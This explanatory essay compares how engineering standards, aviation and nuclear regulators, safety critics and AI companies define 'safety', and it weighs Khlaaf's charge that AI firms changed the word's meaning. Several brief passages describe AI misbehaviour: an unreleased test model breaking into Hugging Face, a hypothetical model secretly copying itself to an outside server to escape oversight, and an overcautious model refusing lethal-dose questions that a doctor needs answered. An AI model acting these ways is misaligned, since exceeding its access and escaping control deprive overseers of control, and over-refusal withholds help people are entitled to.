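# What "safety" means to AI companies, aviation and regulators

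## What a claim that something is safe has to specify

In engineering, "safe" usually means that the risk of harm is low enough to accept, but different groups apply that definition differently. An AI company may call a chatbot safe because it seldom gives out instructions for making weapons. An aviation authority calls an airliner safe because a fatal crash is very unlikely under stated conditions. Other regulators may mean only that a product meets the test in a statute. Some safety engineers accuse AI companies of changing the meaning of the word. To judge such disputes, a reader needs a few terms that predate today's AI systems and a way to check whether two people who both say "safe" are making the same claim.

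### Harm, hazard and risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, provides a common starting vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it for people who write technical standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

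*On the Meaning of AI Safety*, by the safety researcher Ibrahim Habli (2024), describes a hazard in which software misclassifies a "slow down" traffic sign in fog. The mistake causes harm only if it leads to a collision. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. An engineer would therefore estimate how often the car meets such signs in fog, how often the software misclassifies them, and how often a driver or an automatic brake still prevents the collision. The engineer would estimate severity separately, since a collision could dent a bumper or kill a pedestrian.

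Engineers combine probability and severity in different ways. Habli multiplies them. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, uses a grid of severity and probability categories. Anything that could kill a person or cost $10 million or more is "Catastrophic", the top severity category, and a chance below about one in a million is "Improbable". The two methods can rate the same hazards differently. One hazard might have a one-in-10,000 chance of killing one person over the life of a system, and another a one-in-10-million chance of killing 1,000. Multiplication gives 0.0001 expected deaths for both. The grid rates the first at least Serious but the second only Medium, because the second is Improbable and the grid has no higher severity category for killing more than one person.

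The word "risk" therefore also needs care. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) lists several technical uses of it, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability and its statistical expectation value.

Acceptable risk is the highest level of risk at which a stated authority lets people use a system. ISO/IEC treat the term as a synonym for "tolerable risk", which they prefer, and tie the level to "the current values of society". They also warn that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* likewise distinguishes absolute safety, the everyday sense, from relative safety, the only kind engineers can deliver, in which harm is unlikely but still possible.

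### Reliability and security

A reliable system consistently does what its designers specified. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, a railway signal that often breaks down but always turns red when it does is unreliable, but it strands passengers without hurting them.

Aviation accidents suggest that a system can meet its specification and still be dangerous. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. It attributes the accidents to requirements that failed to deal with some hazard. Its example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control function MCAS, whose engineering had not dealt with a fault in a single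 sensor. The claim is sweeping, but even if there were a few exceptions, the pattern would be evidence against using a low failure rate as proof of safety.

Security is harder to separate from safety, because specialists draw the line in two places. Bloomfield and Rushby use safety for harm the system may do to its surroundings, and security for harm the surroundings may do to the system. Others distinguish the two by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety in terms of unintended harm and security in terms of deliberate attack. Habli likewise treats unintended harm as an accident or incident and malicious harm as a security event. By this distinction, a driverless car can be safe in normal conditions yet open to remote hacking, while a medical AI system can resist data theft and still be unsafe because of its biases.

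Dividing safety from security by the direction of harm often gives the same result as dividing them by intent, but not always. Suppose a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. This is a safety failure by direction, because the harm runs from the chatbot to its surroundings, but a security failure by intent, because the criminal acted maliciously. AI companies deal with such cases constantly, and many call this work "safety". Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use as a safety matter.

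The boundary affects which evidence is relevant. Lin and colleagues compare a message corrupted by random noise with one altered by an enemy. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, lets the recipient detect the noise. It doesn't protect against the enemy, who can compute a new checksum for the altered message, so the sender needs a secret key. Similarly, a failure rate measured on ordinary users is weak evidence of what a determined attacker can get the system to do.

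### Four definitions of safety

William Lowrance wrote *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) after a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. *Public safety*, an editorial in *Physics Today* (Davis, 1976), explains the idea behind the book's title. Scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk, but the public or its representatives must decide whether it is acceptable, and a thing is safe if they judge its risk acceptable. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, cite Lowrance for what they call a dominant definition in safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The ISO/IEC (1990) edition of Guide 51 used the same wording. In aviation, the definition comes from Annex 19 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The current text is in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to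 Annex 19* (2025).

| Definition | What safety is | Harms it names | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowrance, as Davis presents him | Acceptable risk | None in particular | The public or its representatives |
| Guide 51, from ISO/IEC | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | Damage to health, property or the environment | "Society"; in practice a standards committee or the manufacturer |
| MIL-STD-882E, from the Department of Defense | Freedom from conditions that can cause harm | Death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment, property or the environment | Nobody, since the definition has no level to judge |
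| Annex 19, from ICAO | Risks "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level" | Only "risks associated with aviation activities" | The definition names no one |

Read literally, the military standard's definition of "safety" makes every fueled aircraft and every loaded weapon unsafe, because each contains a condition that can kill. The Department of Defense does not run its programs on that reading. The same standard defines "system safety" separately, as work to achieve acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. It defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the proper authority will accept without further mitigation. A representative of the system's users must agree before that authority accepts a risk in the two highest bands. A reader who quotes only the definition of "safety" will therefore misdescribe the department's practice.

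Other official sources also use loose wording. In a US government glossary, NIST lists the military definition of *safety* beside another, which is the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. After their formal definition, ISO/IEC explain more plainly that "safe" means protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm. That explanation leaves out a reactor meltdown, which is very unlikely, but the formal definition takes severity into account and so still covers it.

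Annex 19 defines aviation safety in terms of reaching an acceptable level, but it no longer requires each state to declare its overall level. ICAO's older definition, which Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, still lists in its *safety* entry, at least named harm to persons and damage to property. Amendment 2, applicable since November 26, 2026, kept the Annex 19 definition but replaced the rule that each state establish an "acceptable level of safety performance". ICAO explains that states had struggled to set one. They now choose indicators, with targets where appropriate.

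Defining safety as acceptable risk also raises a problem of principle, because people accept risks for the sake of benefits, and a product can therefore become "safe" merely by becoming more useful. A patient with a failing heart may sensibly agree to an operation that kills one patient in five, but hardly anyone would call that operation safe. Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that nobody should consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits, and ISO/IEC list cost effectiveness among the factors that can determine tolerable risk. The military wording avoids this problem, but it sets a standard that almost nothing can meet. Engineers have mostly settled for acceptable risk, which is workable if the speaker discloses the judgments behind the word "acceptable".

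### The five parts of a safety claim

A complete safety claim specifies the harm, who could suffer it, which system could cause it and in what use, what level of it is acceptable, and who judges. Each part is needed because people who specified it differently have reached different verdicts on the same product.

Safety engineers traditionally count damage to health, property and the environment as harm. People disagree about whether to add injustice, distress or loss of human control over AI, and Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure to include systemic harms. Even for physical harm, it can be unclear which events a designer should be responsible for. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, asks whether a bridge designer's responsibility ends at structural reliability or extends to other bad events. Designers can often solve problems that later users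 cannot, but they can't predict every use.

Whether a harm counts can depend on who suffers it. ICAO's definition of an aircraft accident excludes injuries that one person inflicts on another, and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the areas open to passengers and crew. By contrast, ISO and IEC tell writers of consumer standards to consider vulnerable consumers, who may be unable to understand a hazard. For example, a cleaning fluid that poses a tolerable risk to adults can pose an intolerable one to toddlers.

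A safety claim has to specify both the system and its use, because the hazards depend on the setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, extends this to a claim that is too strong as a general rule: only an application can be safe or unsafe. It compares "AI safety" to "laptop safety", but concedes that some airplanes are dangerous even in the hands of a skilled pilot. Still, the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know where customers will use it, which leaves much of the hazard analysis to whoever builds the application. Use also includes predictable misuse, which ISO/IEC expect designers to plan for.

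A claim that something is safe has to give the unit for its level of risk, because "one death in a million" could mean per flight, per hour, per year or per chatbot reply, and those are very different risks. It also has to specify who decided that the risk was acceptable. Habli calls acceptability a social notion and wants the people a system affects, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Fischhoff similarly argues that nobody should make the decision without considering the views of everyone who may face the risk. If a product's maker sets the limit itself, its claim that the product is safe is weaker, even if every number is correct.

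Suppose someone claims that, on adult wards where staff follow the manual, a particular infusion pump will seriously injure no more than one patient per ten million infusions, a limit that the national device regulator set. This claim has all five parts. It may be false, but a critic knows what evidence would show that.

### How an argument about safety goes wrong

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. Consider this one:

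1. An AI model passes its maker's safety tests, so it is safe.
2. Hospitals may use safe products.
3. Therefore hospitals may use the model.

The maker's tests measure how often the model produces forbidden content, such as instructions for a weapon. They cover risks mostly to members of the public, using a set of test prompts and a passing score that the maker chose. The hospital's rule covers injury to patients from a product in clinical use, at a level that health authorities tolerate. A model could produce forbidden content in one reply out of 100,000 and still recommend a wrong drug dose in one reply out of 200, because a wrong dose in polite, permitted language breaks none of the content rules. The argument needs the extra premise that a model which rarely produces forbidden content also rarely injures patients, and the maker's tests provide no evidence for it. The tests might even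 mislead, because a model that refuses every question about lethal doses would score well but could withhold information that a doctor needs to treat an overdose.

Compound terms make this slip easy. According to the *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the word's meaning may change gradually in a phrase such as "product safety" and completely in one such as "functional safety". "AI safety" is also a compound term, and a listener cannot tell from the phrase alone how much the meaning of "safety" has changed.

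In the hospital example, the two parties have different harms in mind, and the remedy is to name the harms. In other disputes, the parties agree on the harm but disagree about how much of it to allow. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which, according to the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman, amounts to a car not being dangerous enough to recall. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) thinks that acceptable safety demands more, and asks whether the reader would rather eat something non-toxic or something edible. Both sides are talking about the risk that cars pose, so naming the harm won't settle the dispute. They have to argue about how much risk to allow and who gets to decide.

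The speaker may also have no specific meaning in mind. A company that announces "our AI is safe" without specifying a harm, use or level of risk is making a claim too vague for any test result to contradict. Customers will decide for themselves what it means, and some will assume they are protected from every hazard, a misreading that ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns about. In such cases, Guide 51 advises replacing "safe" with the objective, so that a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one.

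## The safety engineers' view: AI companies have changed the meaning

Some safety engineers believe that the slip in the hospital example is routine in the AI industry. They argue that AI companies check whether a model behaves as its developers want and report the result as "safety", which means a different kind of work in aviation or nuclear power. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, makes this argument most fully in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits.

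### Alignment as a system requirement

Khlaaf distinguishes system requirements from safety requirements. A system requirement describes what a system should do to satisfy the people who want it, while a safety requirement limits the harm the system may do to its surroundings, even when it does exactly what those people wanted. Khlaaf classes alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, as a system requirement because it concerns what people want from the system. A developer who shows that a model is aligned has shown that it works as intended, but harm can come from the intent itself or from failed attempts to carry it out.

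In her example, the system requirement for a driverless car is that it must get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, traveling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. (A car that brakes at that rate takes ten seconds to slow from 65 to 20 miles per hour.) A car that always reached its lane by cutting in front of motorcyclists would meet the system requirement but break the safety requirement.

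In a hazard analysis, engineers list the hazards, rate the risk of each, devise measures against the worst ones, and then rate them all again. The measures become the safety requirements. In one of Khlaaf's sample entries, a skin-cancer classifier misses tumors on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples. In another, workers who label hateful text for a model's training suffer lasting distress. That harm can occur before the model has any users, so testing the finished model's answers would not reveal it. Khlaaf objects that a developer who equates safety with alignment can skip the hazard analysis altogether.

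Some evidence suggests that developers skip structured hazard identification. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that all the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, had published safety frameworks, but none described in detail a structured way of identifying hazards. The companies may have done analyses they did not publish.

Khlaaf argues that even a system with good aims needs a risk assessment, because complex systems that meet well-meant specifications still cause harms that nobody had explored. This is her answer to the objection that a fully aligned system would be harmless because people value not being harmed. Her answer is convincing about the need for evidence, since a developer can't know that a specification covers every harm without looking for hazards. It is a less convincing reason to deny, as she does,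 that alignment is part of safety. By her own account, safety covers failures in the attempt to meet an intent, and a misaligned model is such a failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for frontier AI, calls goal misspecification, in which developers give a system the wrong objective, a well-established hazard. Alignment research would then address one family of hazards, and the engineers could still complain that companies present it as the whole of safety.

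### Models without an operating domain

Khlaaf wants developers to specify the setting a system is designed for, because its hazards depend on that setting. Makers of driverless cars already do this with an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions in which the car is designed to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. General-purpose models had no such statement when Khlaaf wrote, and she argues that this made their safety impossible to evaluate, because they had too many possible uses and therefore too many hazards.

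Under Khlaaf's proposal, an analyst would describe each intended use by its application, the people involved, how harm could arise (such as through training data or a sensor), legally protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. The analyst would then look for hazards in combinations of these. A company that sold the same model to hospitals and to advertisers would need two assessments. Khlaaf compares this with aircraft certification, which has no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

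Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the work of 96 experts. The report defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Drawing on Leveson, Dobbe argues that safety is a property of the whole system of software, users, operators and rules, and that the report mistakes a model's reliability for safety. For example, a very accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious operator single out a minority. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems.

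The criticism of the 2025 definition is fair but a little overstated. As Dobbe acknowledges, the definition also mentioned malicious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings, and the report recommended system safety methods. A new edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has since come out.

A harder problem for both critics is that a general-purpose model has no natural operating domain. Its developer can forbid some uses by contract but cannot list every use that customers will find. Some dangers, such as a chatbot being coaxed into giving instructions for a weapon, don't belong to any application that an analyst could have assessed in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply that the misuse of new technology is an old problem and not a hazard in the traditional engineering sense. Yet under ISO/IEC Guide 51,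 whose definition of safety they quote, designers are expected to plan for predictable misuse, though the guide was probably not written with terrorists in mind. Dobbe is more consistent in arguing that if nobody can specify a model's domain, it should not be used where a failure could kill. Hospitals and power stations could follow that advice, but it offers little help with a chatbot that the public already uses for all kinds of tasks.

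### Borrowed terms and missing thresholds

By 2025 the accusation had become harsher. Khlaaf and her co-author Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the established terms and methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones. They worry mainly about military use. A defense official who reads that a model has a "safety case" may assume that its risk is below an agreed limit, although no public body has set such a limit for AI.

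The borrowed term "red-teaming" can mislead. In computer security, a red team stages an attack on an organization to see whether its staff detect it and how they respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful, and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf pointed out in 2023 that engineers already called this kind of work boundary or stress testing. The exercise is useful, but it does not test whether the company would notice and stop a real attack, though a buyer with a security background might think it does.

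Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that the new meaning has made safety easier to dismiss. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". They reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

Their larger complaint is that nobody has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. They cite safety integrity levels, which engineers assign to protective functions such as an emergency shutdown. At level 1, the function may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed; at level 4, only 0.001 to 0.01 percent. AI companies, by contrast, claim things like a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe.

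But Khlaaf herself says such numbers are not yet available for AI. In her 2023 paper, she calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. An AI developer might object that the engineers are asking for the impossible, but the engineers would conclude that the models are not ready for any use that requires such a number.

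Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr on how a society should set a limit. Starr was an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered probabilistic risk analysis. Like Lowrance, he held that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks but not decide which to accept. He added that letting them decide as well is a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept.

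The figures they quote come from *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981). Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of everyday risk that people normally accept. Designers would aim for one death a year per 100 million people, a hundredth of the minimum risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. (The abstract misstates this target as 0.1 deaths per million people, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat the error. The correct figure is 0.01.) The wide gap between the limit and the target left room for errors in the risk estimates. In a town of 50,000 people, the limit would allow an average of five deaths a year, while the target would allow an average of one every 2,000 years.

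Starr's proposal is an awkward model for critics of industry power because it relied heavily on the industry's economic self-interest. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history, Starr worked at the Electric Power Research Institute and argued that owners who wanted to protect an expensive plant might often demand more safety than the public would. Under the proposal, the NRC would have set rules for features that protect only the public, such as containment, and checked that companies acted in their own interest.

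Under the NRC's final goals, from 1986, an average person's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should instead be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents, if they live within a mile of a plant. A similar goal covered cancer deaths within ten miles. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the goal for prompt deaths is one in 2 million a year, 200 times stricter than Starr's upper limit.

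The NRC's history also weakens the claim that AI companies discarded thresholds settled in the early Cold War. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" without defining it, and regulators had no final numerical goal for three decades. Even in 1986, the NRC told its staff not to base a license on the goals alone. But the way the NRC arrived at its numbers does support Khlaaf and Myers West. It held workshops with public interest groups as well as industry, published a draft for comment, and ran a two-year trial. Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable process behind the AI companies' thresholds, though they admit that agreeing on limits can take decades.

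In a 1969 paper, Starr inferred what risks the public would tolerate from accident statistics rather than by asking people, and suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen reworked the data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975) and found the results far too sensitive to the assumptions. For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but another plausible method gave about $100. Starr's paper included caveats that people often left out when citing its results. Attempts to infer an acceptable level of AI risk from past behavior could run into the same problems.

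### Hazard analysis for loss of control

Khlaaf and Myers West describe existential risks from AI as speculative and want to focus on demonstrated failures. Other researchers have tried to apply ordinary hazard analysis to loss of human control over AI, usually with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's work. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each process, lists the control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how each might happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that Leveson's theory already treats safety as a matter of control. In that theory, a system becomes unsafe when its controller no longer keeps it within set limits.

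The early results are promising but limited. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for controlling an AI model, and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They do not address alignment, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of humans.

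*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a rule that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The rule has the same form as Khlaaf's rule about changing lanes, but it gives no unit for comparing oversight with autonomy, whereas an inspector can measure 2 meters per second squared. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also reports that it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify to begin with.

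Even so, this work weakens one part of the engineers' case. If hazard analysis can describe how people might lose control of an AI system, the engineering meaning of "safety" does not exclude that danger. Khlaaf and Myers West can still argue that the danger is unlikely or poorly supported by evidence, but not that calling it a safety problem misuses the word.

### Whether anyone changed the meaning on purpose

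There is good evidence that "safety" often means something different in AI than in older industries. Both the definitions and the activities called red-teaming differ. The difference predates Khlaaf's paper. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (January 2023), an engineering survey, describes AI safety as a field that tries to ensure a system operates as its designer intended and completes its task without harming humans. Khlaaf would call the first aim a requirement and only the second safety. Some researchers have since adopted her separation of safety, security and alignment, as in the robotics paper *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024).

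Safety science has never had a single definition of safety, which makes it harder to show that AI companies changed an established one. Guide 51 and the US military standard define the word differently, and Khlaaf and Myers West are inconsistent about the point that is supposed to separate safety from alignment. They write in one passage that safety-critical risks concern failures in the attempt to meet an intent, "and not the intent itself", but later include harm "due to the system intent itself", as Khlaaf did in 2023. Khlaaf's severity scale also lists manipulation and discrimination alongside death and injury, which some safety researchers might call concept creep. The engineers do share a procedure, which is to identify the hazards in a particular use and then show that the risk is acceptable. They have a stronger case that AI companies dropped this procedure than that the companies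 changed a definition.

The evidence that anyone changed the meaning deliberately is weak. In 2023 Khlaaf blamed "silos between communities" and the unwritten knowledge of safety and security practitioners. Dobbe finds it understandable that computer scientists would use their own discipline's technical tools. Even Khlaaf and Myers West, whose title includes the word "co-option", write that the weakening of safety principles may have happened "purposely or inadvertently". They identify a motive, since looser standards would help companies sell AI to armed forces, and they describe the industry's lobbying. But they cite no internal document or testimony showing that a company chose the word to avoid hazard analysis.

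In 2022 Khlaaf and four co-authors published a hazard analysis framework for language models that write code, which they had developed at OpenAI and adapted from the US military standard. At least one leading company therefore knew about the older method well before critics accused the industry of abandoning it, so ignorance is not a complete explanation either.

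## The AI developers' view: safety means preventing severe harm and keeping models under control

AI developers use "safety" in several ways. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI applied the label "Safety" in its newsroom to new protections for teenagers, a report on deceptive operations run with AI, an update to its rules for model behavior, and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. It labeled a post about detecting misaligned models "Security".

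The leading developers usually use "safe" in one of four senses: a model refuses harmful requests, it does not undermine human oversight, its dangerous abilities stay below a threshold or have matching safeguards, or it protects vulnerable users such as teenagers. Sometimes they don't specify which sense they mean. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opens with the belief that AI should be "fair, safe, and freely available", which is compatible with any of the four.

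### Refusing harmful requests

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 edition was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request. A model is safe in this sense if it refuses requests for a nerve gas recipe, however they are worded. Refusal is fairly easy to test, because a tester can send thousands of forbidden requests and count how many the model answers. The result depends on what the company forbids and how hard the testers try to get around the refusals.

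The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values, which are care, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, keeping harm to a minimum, and faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. That covers actions as well as answers, which matters now that models run code and use computers. Care includes producing work that people can rely on. The hospital model that politely recommends a wrong drug dose might therefore break no safety boundary, but it would fail on care and perhaps on foreseeable consequences.

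In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two editions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show the model, or the reader, what to do in hard cases. If he is right, the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior is least clear in the cases where people are most likely to disagree.

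### Accepting human oversight

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which helps shape the model's training, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "broadly safe", meaning that Claude should not undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. Anthropic generally gives this priority over Claude's other ethical commitments because imperfect training could leave a model with bad values without anyone noticing, and people must be able to find and fix the fault. Claude may openly refuse a task it considers wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape their control.

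A model that wrote a phishing email for a criminal would fail to refuse a harmful request but could still be "broadly safe". A model that refused to help any criminal but secretly copied itself to an outside server would not be broadly safe.

OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic on this point. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that the October edition of the Model Spec added a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or shut down a model. A month later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

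This sense of "safety" should be somewhat familiar to safety engineers, because oversight of a model resembles an emergency shutdown. But neither company has set a limit on how often oversight may fail, as a safety integrity level would for a shutdown system.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it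 releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified them.

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An airliner crash that killed 300 people would easily reach the top severity category in the US military standard but would fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers lesser harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention.

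OpenAI closely tracks a severe harm only if it is also plausible, measurable, beyond what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and moved it to other policies. Google DeepMind made the opposite decision about the same ability in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" for much the same dangers as OpenAI tracks.

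OpenAI tests whether a model reaches a threshold by using a version that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A model that refuses every dangerous request in ordinary use can therefore still reach the High threshold. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since better tools or prompting may later reveal more.

If a model does reach High, staff write a report on its safeguards. They consider the risk of a malicious user exploiting the model separately from the risk of a misaligned model causing harm by itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an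 equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to find that doing so did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a basic weakness of thresholds, because a developer that underestimates a model's abilities will take too few precautions.

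### What changed in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses "catastrophic risk", giving existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples. It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the think tank GovAI, the original 2023 policy defined the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

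In February 2026 Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It now says it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide measures, the ones it thinks would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

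Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, which apply to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with models this capable can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases.

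The revised policy also changes how Anthropic decides whether a risk is acceptable. The earlier policy aimed to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now publishes reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Benefits can justify even a large risk, as with the heart operation that kills one patient in five. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decision. The board and an independent trust must also approve it if the justification depends heavily on the dangers that rivals' models pose anyway.

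Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives its conclusions in words. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to detect "very unlikely". A reader can't tell from these words whether the company means one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

### Protecting users

Protecting users is the sense of "safety" closest to ordinary product safety. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* calls for teenagers to have "safe and trustworthy AI", with age checks, tools for families and enforceable regulation. The harm usually comes to one identifiable person at a time, so doctors, parents and courts can find out about it. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to stop eating would be a serious safety failure in this sense, but the harm would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

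The table sorts the companies' claims by the five parts of a safety claim.

| Document | Harm | Who could suffer it | System and use | Acceptable level | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, from OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The public | Frontier models, in a planned release or during development | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from staff and oversight by a board committee |
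| Model Spec of October 2026, as Newsroom America describes it | Breaches of safety boundaries and other foreseeable harm | Users and others affected | OpenAI's models, in applications that developers direct | Firm boundaries, with judgment elsewhere | OpenAI |
| Constitution for Claude | Loss of the human ability to oversee and correct AI | People in general | Claude, in any use | No number, but a very high priority | Anthropic |
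| Responsible Scaling Policy, from Anthropic | Existential threats, destabilization of global systems | People in general | Anthropic's public models and some internal ones | Risks that the benefits justify | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust |
| Frontier Safety Framework, from Google DeepMind | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control | The public | Frontier models that reach a critical capability level | Risk that the company finds acceptable | Google's internal governance bodies |
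| Public policy agenda, from OpenAI | "Potential harms" to young people | Teenagers | AI at home, in school and in preparing for work | None stated | Regulators, with tools for families |

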